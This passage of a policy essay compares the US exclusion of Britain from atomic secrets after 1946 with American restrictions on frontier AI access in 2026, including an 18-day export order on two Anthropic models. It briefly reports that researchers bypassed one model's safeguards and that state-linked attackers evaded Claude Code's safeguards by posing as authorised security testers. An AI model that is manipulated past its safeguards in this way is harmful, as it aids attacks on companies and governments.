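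The loss of British expertise is harder to assess. Lee notes that few members of the British mission would have accepted the official American history's low opinion of their engineering work. The Americans did not need British help to build more fission bombs, but their interest in British designs in 1958 suggests that they had missed some useful ideas over the previous twelve years.

Secrecy also made joint defence harder. Automatic Ballpoint says that in July 1946, the month before Truman signed the Act, the head of the RAF agreed to prepare at least two British bases to handle American atomic bombs. American bombers came to Britain in 1948 without an explicit agreement on how the United States could use them. Brown writes that the British were "in the dark" about the American air plan, which severely limited their own defence planning. This was a risk for the United States too, because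 its bombers depended on British airfields.

American overseers had a similar problem. The Los Angeles Review of Books' review of Wellerstein's *Restricted Data* describes members of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy trying to learn how many nuclear weapons the country had, of what kinds and where. Congress was supposed to judge the weapons programme, and the members had a legal right to this information, but George Marshall, the secretary of defense, had refused an earlier request because he feared for national security.

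The mistrust was most obvious in negotiations. The American and British governments were already planning to fight a future war together when the American official Edmund Gullion suggested the name "modus vivendi" for their 1948 arrangement. He chose it because, he said, diplomats mostly used the term for "relations between adversaries".

Excluding Britain had some benefits. It gave Fuchs fewer new American secrets to betray and spared Washington from explaining to France and other allies why Britain received information they could not have. It also slowed countries that knew less than Britain, as when Britain refused to help France with enrichment.

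Secrecy may have kept some governments from ever starting a programme, because they could not buy the knowledge or the plant. This may have been its largest gain, but it is also the hardest to measure, because a programme that never began leaves few records and such countries do not appear in a table of successful tests.

American officials also had to decide without knowing how long their monopoly would last. According to the *American Scientist*, Groves eventually settled on an estimate of twenty years. Offending Britain might have seemed reasonable for a monopoly that long, but the monopoly lasted only four years. In *The Winning Weapon*, Herken (1980) calls the 1946 belief that the bomb would be the winning weapon illusory, and argues that American diplomats failed to turn the monopoly into an advantage in their dealings with Moscow.

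On this evidence, shutting out Britain seems to have done the United States more harm than good. It improved security only modestly, because the worst leaks had already happened, while the disputes over uranium and military planning lasted for years. A strict agreement with Britain and Canada, limited to people whom both sides had vetted, would probably have served the United States better. The case for refusing France was stronger, since France had less to offer in return and sharing with it would have helped create another nuclear power.

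### Where the historians differ

Gowing's *Independence and Deterrence*, the official history of 1945 to 1952, concentrates on decisions at the top of the British government. Her view that the bomb grew out of general assumptions about British power implies that the Act mainly affected how Britain built it. In *Dissenting Visions*, Roitto (2015) objects that she underestimated Parliament, which referred to atomic energy on 150 occasions in 1945 and 1946. He argues that this scrutiny limited what ministers could do in secret. He also thinks the Americans applied "atomic diplomacy" to Britain, withholding cooperation to strengthen their own position after the war. This interpretation makes the damage to Britain look more deliberate than the confused events of 1946 suggest.

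Paul gives more weight to broken promises and to uranium, and attributes postwar American atomic policy mostly to officials rather than the president. Greenberg disagrees and treats Truman's signature on the Act as the clearest sign of what Truman wanted. Truman's letter of April 1946 supports Greenberg. Gustafson's account is closer to Paul's, because it describes a new president who had no settled opinion on atomic energy and relied on advisers who wanted to keep the monopoly.

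Gustafson and Skinner both doubt that Britain and the United States had a special partnership to lose. Gustafson argues that their wartime closeness was an illusion, encouraged by Roosevelt's vague promises, and that it ended when their interests diverged. If so, Britain seems to have lost an expected benefit more than an established right. But the Hyde Park text was explicit about cooperation after the war, so British leaders had some reason to expect it.

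Baylis sees more continuity. *Sharing Nuclear Secrets* (Baylis and Eames, 2023) examines the Anglo-American nuclear relationship since 1939 in terms of trust and mistrust. According to a summary by the bookseller Abbey's, it concludes that ambiguity kept the two in balance. One chapter describes 1945 to 1952 as a breakdown and "partial rebirth" of trust. This fits the exchanges of 1948 better than an account in which cooperation stopped in 1946 and restarted in 1958. Penney still received no weapons data in those years.

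Francis Gavin's *Strategies of Inhibition* (2015), which covers a much longer period of American policy, argues that stopping the spread of nuclear weapons, to friends as well as enemies, was a central aim of American strategy. On this view, the burden on allies was often intended. The refusal to help the French nuclear force in the 1960s is good evidence for this. The Act is weaker evidence, because Congress never seems to have made a separate decision about Britain.

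Wellerstein's *Restricted Data* (2021) follows the growth of nuclear secrecy inside the United States and is less concerned with which foreign country lost most. The review in Bunk emphasises his argument that the bomb helped to make secrecy a permanent institution there. Comparing only Britain with the Soviet Union leaves out that domestic harm, which continued after both countries had the bomb.

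## How have American limits on AI fallen on allies since 2025?

In June 2026 the United States again cut its allies off from an American technology it considered dangerous. The Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from the two newest AI models made by the American company Anthropic, which switched both models off worldwide to comply. The department withdrew the order after 18 days. The order was much harsher on allies than the export rule the Biden administration published in January 2025, which exempted 18 of them.

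### Four things a government can restrict

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Its developer trains it by using thousands of specialised chips to adjust a very large set of numbers, called the model weights, until the model performs well. Anyone who has the weights can run the model. Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of their best models secret, and their customers send requests over the internet and receive answers. Other developers, including several in China, publish open-weight models, which anyone can download.

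A government can therefore try to control chips, weights, research methods, or access to a model that its owner runs. Chips are physical goods that few companies can make, so officials can count them and stop shipments. Stopping shipments slows a country that wants to train its own models, although its companies may still rent chips in a data centre abroad. Weights are a computer file. A licence rule can stop a developer from sending them overseas, but no government can get them back once someone has copied them.

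Research methods are harder to control because much of the knowledge is in people's heads or in published papers. American law restricts some of it by treating the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as a "deemed export". Chris McGuire, a former State Department and White House official, told ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod* that the Biden administration generally exempted emerging technologies from that rule because it worried about the effect on American business.

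Access is the quickest to withdraw, because a customer who uses a model on someone else's servers never has a copy of it, and the owner can cut the customer off within minutes. But a rival can still benefit from access by collecting the model's answers and training its own model on them, a technique called distillation.

### The diffusion rule of January 2025

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the Commerce Department's export controls, published its AI diffusion rule on 13 January 2025, a week before Biden left office. The rule tightened controls on chips and introduced the first controls on model weights. According to BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, the aim was to give industry a predictable three-year plan while reducing the risks from an unchecked spread of the most advanced models and the largest chip clusters.

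The rule divided countries into three groups. Eighteen allies and partners, including Britain, Canada, France, Germany and Japan, could buy chips with effectively no restrictions, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. China and other countries under an American arms embargo stayed under tight controls. The rule capped imports for the countries in between, which number about 120 according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export*.

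A buyer in a middle-group country could import the equivalent of about 1,700 advanced chips a year without a licence. A company that passed a security review could buy up to 320,000 by the end of 2027. BIS set that limit one generation behind what it thought a developer would need to train the most advanced models. Companies from first-group countries could also build data centres in middle-group countries, but had to keep at least three-quarters of their AI computing power in the first group.

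The rule on weights covered models that had taken more than 10²⁶ calculations to train, but exempted open-weight models. Officials would normally refuse a licence to export the covered weights, except to the first group.

Some American allies, including the NATO members Poland, Portugal and Greece, were in the middle group rather than the first. European Union officials worried about access to chips.

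President Donald Trump's administration dropped the rule on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) argued that the rule would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". Jeffery Kessler, the official in charge, promised an inclusive strategy towards trusted countries that would still keep the technology from adversaries. The bureau said it would issue a replacement.

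### The order of 12 June 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave selected organisations access to a model called Claude Mythos Preview so that they could find and repair flaws in important software. Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models*, recalls hearing foreign diplomats complain that the programme was initially open only to American participants. Anthropic later extended it to organisations in more than fifteen countries.

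McGuire thinks the arrival of Mythos transformed American policy, which had largely left developers alone until then. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American government's testing body, signed new agreements to examine models before release. These brought the number of participating developers to five, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. On 2 June an executive order created a voluntary process for reviewing frontier models before release.

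Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 a week later, on 9 June. The two shared an underlying model but had different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against misuse, especially in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of trusted Glasswing partners could use it. (Some press reports confuse it with the Mythos Preview of April.) The American government and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models, had both helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch.

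Researchers at Amazon then found a way past some of those safeguards, and the American government learned of their report. At 5.21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by News Times, says Anthropic now needed a licence to give either model to a foreign national anywhere in the world, and faced criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane, says the company had roughly 90 minutes to comply.

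Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced that the company was disabling both models for all customers. Americans lost access too because the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality.

| Period in 2026 | Customers with access to Fable 5 | Customers with access to Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 to 12 June | The public, in countries Anthropic served | A small number of Glasswing partners |
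| 12 to 26 June | None | None |
| 26 to 30 June | None | More than 100 American organisations |
| From 1 July | The public again | American organisations, with other Glasswing partners waiting |

### Why the government acted

Lutnick described a general danger in his letter. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report, says officials feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. Anthropic complained that the letter did not explain the specific concern and that officials had given it only verbal evidence of the weakness.

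The government had good reason to worry about the model itself. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 was separated from that ability mainly by its safeguards. If they had failed broadly, a foreign intelligence service could have opened an ordinary account and gained much of Mythos 5's ability. Officials had just learned of one weakness and could not be sure how far it went, which is an argument for stopping access first and investigating afterwards.

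Anthropic argued that the weakness was minor. It tested several less capable models, including the freely available Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and found that they could identify the same software flaws that Fable 5 had in Amazon's report. No tester had found a general way to unlock Fable's dangerous abilities. Anthropic wrote that if governments recalled models over such findings, they would essentially halt all new releases. The company had an obvious interest in saying so, but more than 80 cybersecurity leaders also urged the government to drop the restrictions. They argued that the order made it harder to find and fix flaws, and that Anthropic's models were only an incremental advance on their rivals.

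The administration was also on bad terms with Anthropic. Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, posted that his department had expelled the company three months earlier and that "every passing day" proved it right. But these bad relations probably weren't the main reason for the order, because two weeks later OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request.

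### An unusual use of export law

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice telling a company that it needs a licence for something it might otherwise export freely. The Commerce Department has sent such letters fairly regularly about semiconductors and chipmaking equipment bound for China, according to Just Security.

An article on Mondaq by the law firm Mayer Brown identifies two legal grounds in the letter to Anthropic. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations allows BIS to require a licence when it finds an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

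Mayer Brown found little precedent for applying either ground in this way. The Commerce Department had controlled weights but never a model as such. It had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software on a remote server was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. Congress was considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought BIS had none. Although the military intelligence rule names particular countries, the order applied to people from every foreign country. Mayer Brown accepted, however, that the public record gave BIS a factual basis for its finding of risk.

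Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. On 18 June four members of Congress wrote to Lutnick to ask which officials or outside experts had evaluated the models, whether unrestricted models could do the same things, and whether the department had followed the notice procedure in the 2018 law. Their questions appear in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026).

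The order affected allies partly because it relied on export law, which divides people into Americans and foreigners. The administration could use export law at once, but it could still have exempted allies, as the diffusion rule had done. Anthropic wrote that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but under a transparent process set out in statute.

### Were Chinese users already excluded?

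Anthropic had barred users in China before the order. Dawn's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025) reported in September 2025 that companies based in China, Russia, North Korea and Iran already could not use Anthropic's commercial services. That month Anthropic extended the ban to organisations more than half owned by companies from such countries, wherever they operated, according to its *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025).

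Most of the people who lost access were therefore in countries where Anthropic was willing to do business, including all the close allies. The order also cut off Chinese citizens who lived in permitted countries and worked for permitted employers.

The order may have had some effect on China as well. Anthropic admitted in 2025 that companies from restricted regions were still getting access to its models, for example through subsidiaries registered elsewhere. The order carried criminal penalties, which Anthropic's own terms did not. Switching the models off also shut out anyone using them under a false identity. But Kimi K2.7 remained available throughout the shutdown, and according to Anthropic's tests it could do everything in the Amazon report. McGuire, who supports regulating frontier models, called it "insane" that Canadians could not use them while loopholes let China get the chips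 used to make such models.

### The British request and the end of the controls

The British government spent the weekend after the order lobbying the White House for an exemption. The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* cites a source close to Trump who told The Telegraph there was "zero chance" of one. Britain had no frontier model of its own, and hospitals, financial firms and government researchers had lost tools without warning. Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, pointed out that the armed forces used the most capable models in drones and cybersecurity.

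An exemption might not have restored British access quickly, because Anthropic could not identify British users any more reliably than American ones. By the time of the G7 summit in Évian, France, insiders expected Trump to lift the restriction for everyone instead of exempting particular countries.

The first relief, however, went only to American organisations, and British companies still could not use Mythos 5. On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain "trusted partners" from the model's licence requirement, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's own. More than 100 American companies and institutions regained access, according to the South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026).

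Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, citing a BIS evaluation of the risks "now presented" by the two models, as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Anthropic had added a safeguard that it said blocked the technique in the Amazon report more than 99 per cent of the time, though the safeguard also blocked harmless requests more often. The company also promised American officials earlier access to new models, faster warnings about weaknesses, and computing power for joint research. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Foreign Glasswing partners still had to wait for Mythos 5 while Anthropic discussed wider access with the government.

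In a letter of 3 August released by the U.S. Senate (2026), Kirsten Gillibrand and four other senators accepted that the administration may have been responding to real security concerns, but objected to its "ad hoc and unpredictable" methods. They warned that allies might turn to Chinese models if they could lose American ones without notice. As evidence, they cited the share price of one Chinese AI developer, which had roughly doubled after the June order. The rise suggests that investors expected the developer to gain customers, but it does not show that any ally had switched.

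### The dispute over testing in Britain

AISI, which the British government set up in 2023, usually tests frontier models before release under voluntary agreements with their developers. Anthropic did not give it Mythos 5.1, which came out on 1 September. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* calls this the first time AISI had missed a pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model. Henry de Zoete, AISI's director, told a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had said no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1. AISI did test OpenAI's most powerful model, GPT-6 Astra, before its release around the same time.

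On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Politico then reported that the White House had asked both companies to withhold new models from the UK AI Security Institute until American authorities had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) covered the request on 25 September. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity.

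Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* includes two reasons that a senior American official gave Politico for the request. The developers were American companies, and the government wanted to make sure its own systems were secure before partners received the models. The second reason is a reasonable concern with a model that is good at finding unknown flaws, because whoever has it first can learn which systems are vulnerable. It supports a short delay for AISI better than a refusal, and the reported request was only for a delay.

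The official also said that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. That seems to conflict with AISI's early access to GPT-6 Astra, unless the Americans had finished testing it first. It is unclear whether Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 because of the same request. British officials told the Financial Times that they saw a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies.

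The British government replied that these risks cross borders and that no country can deal with them alone. The United States also stood to lose from the delay, because AISI could find problems in American models before their release. A Bloomberg report carried by NDTV Profit describes AISI as the best-funded government agency that regularly evaluates powerful models.

On 12 October Narayan announced that Britain had secured access to the most powerful models before their release. The Telegraph had reported the American reversal first. AISI was already evaluating the latest generation, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. When reporters asked how long the arrangement would last, Narayan said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

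### How allies responded

At the G7 summit in June, President Emmanuel Macron of France called the American order a "wake-up call" about the dangers of AI but described the reaction as in some respects "strictly nationalist". Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, said that nobody had done anything wrong, but that countries would be wrong not to diversify. Al Jazeera's *US export ban on Anthropic’s AI models further strains alliances* (2026) reports that the leaders discussed a plan to give "trusted partners" access to the most advanced models but disclosed few details.

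The European Union mostly asked for talks. In late June, while the controls were still in force, the EU and several European governments joined Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure supplies for AI. After the controls ended, the EU sought access to Mythos through Project Glasswing and sent a delegation to Washington to plan a regular dialogue on frontier models, chip supplies and cybersecurity. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said that European legislation was "not up for negotiation". In Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice*, A. J. Bhadelia of the AI company Cohere described governments' approach as working with the Americans where they could and building around them where they could not.

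Kerry, who was acting commerce secretary in 2013, argues that the order undermined the administration's plan to persuade other countries to adopt American AI. He compares the order to Edward Snowden's 2013 leaks about American surveillance, which led European governments to look for alternatives to American technology. But Kerry counts some 46 countries already funding about 135 national AI projects in 2026, so the order strengthened an existing trend.

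Britain had already set up a £500 million fund for domestic AI developers. After a parliamentary committee warned that the country "may not be able to count on its allies" for critical technologies, the government published a £1.1 billion AI sovereignty plan. SC Media UK's *Breaking Down The UK Government’s AI Sovereignty Plan* says £750 million of this is for a national supercomputer and domestic chips. The supercomputer and chips would let Britain run more AI on its own soil, including open-weight models that no foreign government could switch off, but they would not replace Mythos or GPT-6. Alwin Magimay of PA Consulting told the magazine that Britain would remain strategically dependent as long as foreign companies controlled the most capable models.

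The British government also tried to move closer to Washington. Andy Burnham, who had become prime minister in July, told the United Nations on 22 September that Britain was developing an AI defence partnership with the United States to protect critical national infrastructure. *Rise to this moment* (Stan 2026) notes that Burnham gave no further details. The same day, Anthropic and OpenAI released the models that the White House had reportedly asked them to keep from AISI.

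## How far does the nuclear case apply to AI?

The argument that secrecy hurts allies more than rivals fits some American restrictions on AI much better than others. It assumes that allies would otherwise have received the restricted technology lawfully, that the rival would not have, and that the restriction does little to stop the rival from stealing the technology or developing its own. The McMahon Act covered knowledge, materials and equipment in a single law. In AI, the government can restrict chips, model weights, research methods and access to models separately, and these assumptions are not equally true of all four.

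### Chips, weights, methods and access

The argument applies least well to limits on chips. Chinese companies would buy chips lawfully, as allies do, if American law let them, so a ban denies China something valuable that it cannot easily replace. Cody (2026), in *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold*, is sceptical of export controls on software but accepts that restrictions on the machines that print the most advanced chips have slowed China's acquisition of computing power. The nearest nuclear parallel is the joint Anglo-American purchase of uranium, which probably delayed the Soviet bomb more than the Act's secrecy did.

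Chips may be easier to control than nuclear equipment. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, points out that many steps in making chips can each be done by only one to three companies in the world. Each sensitive item that nuclear suppliers control has 6 to 59 manufacturers. The United States can therefore use chip controls against China and still exempt allies, as the diffusion rule of January 2025 did for eighteen of them.

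A ban on exporting weights would change little for allies at present, because the leading American developers do not give their best weights to customers in any country. China would have to steal them, and whether it could depends more on the developers' security than on export law. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no AI company had reached the third of five security levels proposed by researchers at RAND, an American research institute. A company below that level probably could not stop a criminal gang or a disloyal employee, let alone a foreign state.

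Stolen weights would also be useful sooner than the bomb description Fuchs gave Moscow, because a thief with enough chips could run the model at once. But the thief would not learn from the weights how to train the next model.

Research methods are AI's closest equivalent to restricted data. Allies and rivals read the same published papers, so a ban on publication would deprive both of information, whereas a ban on private exchanges would mainly hurt allies. Spies might soon get around either ban. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, estimates that an AI project as secure as Los Alamos would lose its key ideas to rivals between two months and two years after each breakthrough. He bases this estimate on Soviet spying but concedes that the Soviet Union had unusual advantages, including committed communists it could recruit.

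Publication does not guarantee that a rival will benefit. American physicists published their discovery of neptunium, the element that decays into plutonium. According to Ord, Soviet scientists found the article only three years later, after spies had alerted them to plutonium.

All three claims are largely true of access. The June 2026 order cut off lawful customers in allied countries, but Anthropic had already barred Chinese users, and China had capable models of its own. The main exception is distillation, which becomes harder when a rival loses access.

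### How quickly capabilities spread

The harm from losing access depends on how long a country must wait for a substitute. In AI, the best evidence of this wait is how long open-weight models take to catch up with closed ones, whose developers keep the weights private.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines the results of many tests into a single index of model capability. On 29 May 2026 it estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap was eight points on the index, about the same as the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In July, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported that two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier.

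| Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|
| First Soviet bomb behind the first American one | 4 years 1 month |
| First British bomb behind the first American one | 7 years 3 months |
| Open-weight models behind closed ones, general capability, early 2026 (Epoch AI) | 4 months on average |
| Open-weight models behind closed ones, cyber tasks, most of 2025 (UK AISI) | 6 to 10 months |
| Recent open-weight models behind closed ones, cyber tasks (UK AISI) | 4 to 7 months |

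Even the longest AI lag in the table is only about a fifth of the Soviet one. UK AISI found that the gap was narrowing, while Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that it had widened slightly since October 2025. Both may be right, since they measured different abilities over different periods. The lag also varies between tests. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, warns that indexes of this kind test models in simple, standardised set-ups without the coding tools that developers train them to use.

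The nuclear and AI figures also measure different things. Britain's seven years include the time it needed to build factories and a bomb. The AI lag is the time until someone publishes a comparable model, which an ally with the necessary chips can download and run. Losing American models would therefore set an ally back by months rather than years, but the replacement would probably be Chinese, so the ally would be relying on the United States' main rival.

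A lead of a few months can still matter in cybersecurity, because defenders can use even six months to find and repair flaws. Aspen Digital reports that the security company XBOW said GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, was not the next Mythos but would have been if it had come out half a year earlier. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, goes too far in concluding from the progress of such models that limiting access to Mythos no longer matters much.

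### What allies can do alone

In 1946 Britain had scientists who had helped to build the bomb and a claim on half the uranium ore, and it could afford to imitate the American programme. Ord puts American spending on the bomb in the last three years of the war at $1.8 billion. Britain's programme cost about £108 million up to 1953. At the exchange rates of the time, the American programme cost roughly four to six times as much.

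The gap in AI is far larger. America's biggest technology companies will spend some $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, or about 2 per cent of American GDP, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). That is several hundred times the £1.1 billion in Britain's AI sovereignty plan. The comparison is rough, since much of the American computing power will serve customers instead of training new models. But Ord calculates that scientific work made up only 8 per cent of the Manhattan Project's cost. In AI, as in the nuclear case, trained scientists cannot substitute for industrial plant.

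In *The Two Empires of AI*, the British politician Tugendhat lists three things a country needs for independence in AI: a small pool of exceptional researchers, a lot of energy, and investors willing to spend for years. Britain has the researchers but not American-scale investment.

An ally could build a useful model with much less computation if it accepted being slightly behind. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model of January 2026, took about one-eleventh as much computation to train as GPT-5, released less than six months earlier by OpenAI. Kimi scored 148 on Epoch's index and GPT-5 scored 150. Epoch labels its estimate of GPT-5's training computation speculative, and distillation may have helped the Chinese developer. Even so, the figures suggest that an ally with good researchers and a moderate number of chips could stay within a year of the leading models.

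Allies also control parts of the chip supply chain that the United States needs. TRENDS's *The Compute Hierarchy* reports that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes more than 90 per cent of the world's most advanced semiconductors, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML can supply. However, three American companies have well over 60 per cent of the cloud computing market. The chip designer Nvidia has roughly 85 per cent of the market for chips that train frontier models, according to an August article in Fortune (2026). Switching to another company's chips is expensive because developers must also give up Nvidia's software.

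Belfield thinks that allies shut out of an American project could start their own, with chips from the Netherlands and East Asia, researchers from Britain and Canada, and cheap electricity from Canada, France and Scandinavia. He calls this very much a second-best option, partly because the East Asian allies depend on the United States to defend them against China.

This leverage seems weaker than what Britain had with its uranium. Britain could decide by itself whether to release its ore, but these allies would have to act together. Refusing to sell chipmaking machines would also take months or years to hurt American developers, whereas Washington cut off foreign users of Anthropic's models in an evening. Britain also got very little in 1948, even with its ore.

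### Why access can be revoked

When Congress passed the McMahon Act, Penney and his colleagues already knew how a plutonium bomb worked, and the law could not take that knowledge away. Goldschmidt had likewise taken a method of extracting plutonium home to France. When Anthropic switched off its models in June 2026, foreign customers kept the answers they had received and the software they had repaired. But they had learned almost nothing about how to train such a model, and a country could use American models for ten years and still be hardly any closer to making one.

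Foreign researchers at American AI companies can take that knowledge home. They are the nearest equivalent to the British mission at Los Alamos, and an ally that wanted its own frontier model would need to recruit them.

Hosted access is also easier to restore. Anthropic's public model returned after 18 days, while Britain waited nearly twelve years for American weapon designs. Quick restoration limits the harm from any one order but could make governments more willing to issue another. A president can withdraw restored access to a model the next day, whereas the United States could not take back the designs it gave Britain in 1958.

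### Companies in place of the state

In 1946 the Atomic Energy Commission owned America's fissile material and the plants that produced it, so the government did not need a company's agreement to share or withhold them. Private companies developed today's frontier models, largely with private money. *The AI Grand Bargain* (2025) explains that modern AI depends on large-scale computing, which suited companies because they, unlike the government, had already mastered the cloud business.

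Companies usually want foreign customers, so allies have advocates in the American debate that they lacked in 1946. Anthropic publicly objected to the June order. Companies can also refuse the government. According to Fried, writing for the Hudson Institute, the Pentagon asked in early 2026 for unrestricted use of Anthropic's Claude model for any lawful military purpose, and Anthropic declined. The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply-chain risk, a term that Cody says officials normally reserve for companies beholden to Beijing or Moscow.

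Private ownership does not guarantee allies access, because an ally now has to persuade both the companies and Washington. Anthropic left the British testers out when it released Mythos 5.1. The developers also need the government's goodwill, since they can hardly build the power supply for AI without permits. Anthropic estimates that the United States will need 50 gigawatts of new power for AI by 2028, about as much as Argentina uses. A July 2026 article in Fortune argues that even after the June order ended, the United States was still running what amounted to a licensing system for frontier models.

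### The case for restriction

Sharing secrets with a partner gives thieves another place to steal them from. Belfield writes that Fuchs still makes Americans wary of joint projects, since he was perhaps the most important of the atomic spies and a British citizen. The risk of theft is a strong reason to be careful about giving allies weights or unpublished methods, but a weak reason to deny them hosted access, because a customer who never receives the weights cannot leak them.

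Dangerous capabilities are a better reason to limit access. In November 2025 Anthropic revealed that attackers had used its Claude Code tool against about 30 companies and government bodies, and said with high confidence that the Chinese state was behind them. As Cody recounts, the tool did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, and the attackers got past its safeguards by posing as a security company running authorised tests. A developer that checked its customers properly might have stopped them, though Cody takes the deception as evidence that no export rule could have. The case is a stronger argument for reserving the most dangerous capabilities for vetted users of any nationality than for excluding foreigners.

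Belfield argues that a lead over rivals is also valuable because developers who are clearly ahead would feel less pressure to race and could spend more time on security and safety. Sharing with allies need not shorten that lead unless something leaks. In cybersecurity, excluding allies can waste some of the lead's value. According to Cody, Anthropic's Project Glasswing had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in important software before the June shutdown. British and American organisations use much of the same software, so a British defender who finds a flaw may help protect both.

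### Classifying AI research

*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) considers whether the United States could classify AI research on the model of the Atomic Energy Act. Government agencies would decide which discoveries were too dangerous to publish, and researchers who published them anyway would face penalties like those for revealing other classified information.

The main legal obstacle is the First Amendment. Mark and Scher expect courts to treat a ban on publishing research as a prior restraint, which is a government ban on speech before it happens. Courts presume that such bans are unconstitutional unless the speech threatens direct, immediate and irreparable harm. They think a licence requirement for releasing models would be easier to defend, partly because the amendment probably does not protect model weights. Congress would have to pass a new law for either policy.

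A secrecy law for AI would also reach fewer of the relevant people than the McMahon Act did in 1946, when most of those who knew how to build a bomb had worked on one project. American law cannot stop a researcher in London or Beijing from publishing. Deleting information can also reveal that it matters. According to Ord, the first version of the Smyth Report mentioned reactor poisoning, in which a by-product absorbs neutrons and can shut a reactor down. The editors removed the sentence from the second version, but Soviet readers compared the two line by line and realised that the problem was important.

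Many secure government sites employ only citizens, as Belfield notes, so classification could drive foreign researchers out of American companies. Those researchers would take their knowledge home, as the French scientists did when they left Montreal.

It could also recreate the incentive in the 1958 law, which let the United States share weapon designs only with an ally that had made "substantial progress" on its own. Sharing a secret method is safest when the other country already knows most of it, so an ally that wanted American methods would have a reason to build a frontier programme first.

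### An allied development partnership

Belfield proposes instead a partnership in which the United States, its allies and the leading companies would train frontier models together. The computing clusters would be in the United States, and American security agencies would protect them. Allies would contribute money, chips, researchers and energy. The American government would make most of the decisions, but allies could object or leave.

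His model is the programme that developed the F-35 fighter, in which a country's contribution affected how much technology it received and how soon it got the aircraft. He admits that the programme is notorious for delays and cost overruns. He compares private, national and allied AI projects on seven qualities, and ranks the allied project first on five, including safety and legitimacy, second on security and last on feasibility. These rankings are his own judgements, but the one for feasibility is persuasive, because the United States already leads and American companies can raise the money themselves.

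Britain rejected a similar bargain in 1949, when the Americans offered it bombs if it curtailed its own project. Most allies today have no frontier AI programme to give up, so they might find the offer more attractive. But clusters on American soil would still leave the final decision to Washington, which was the problem that worried British ministers.

The partnership would largely avoid the "substantial progress" incentive, because a country could qualify by supplying electricity or chipmaking machines. But Belfield expects allies to get better terms if they can credibly threaten to build a rival project. That would reward some of the same behaviour, though a country would spend much less on making a credible threat than on finishing a programme.

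### Exemptions for trusted allies

An exemption, like the one in the diffusion rule, is simpler than a joint project and could start sooner. To apply an exemption to hosted models, developers would first have to verify their customers' nationality, which Anthropic could not do reliably in June 2026.

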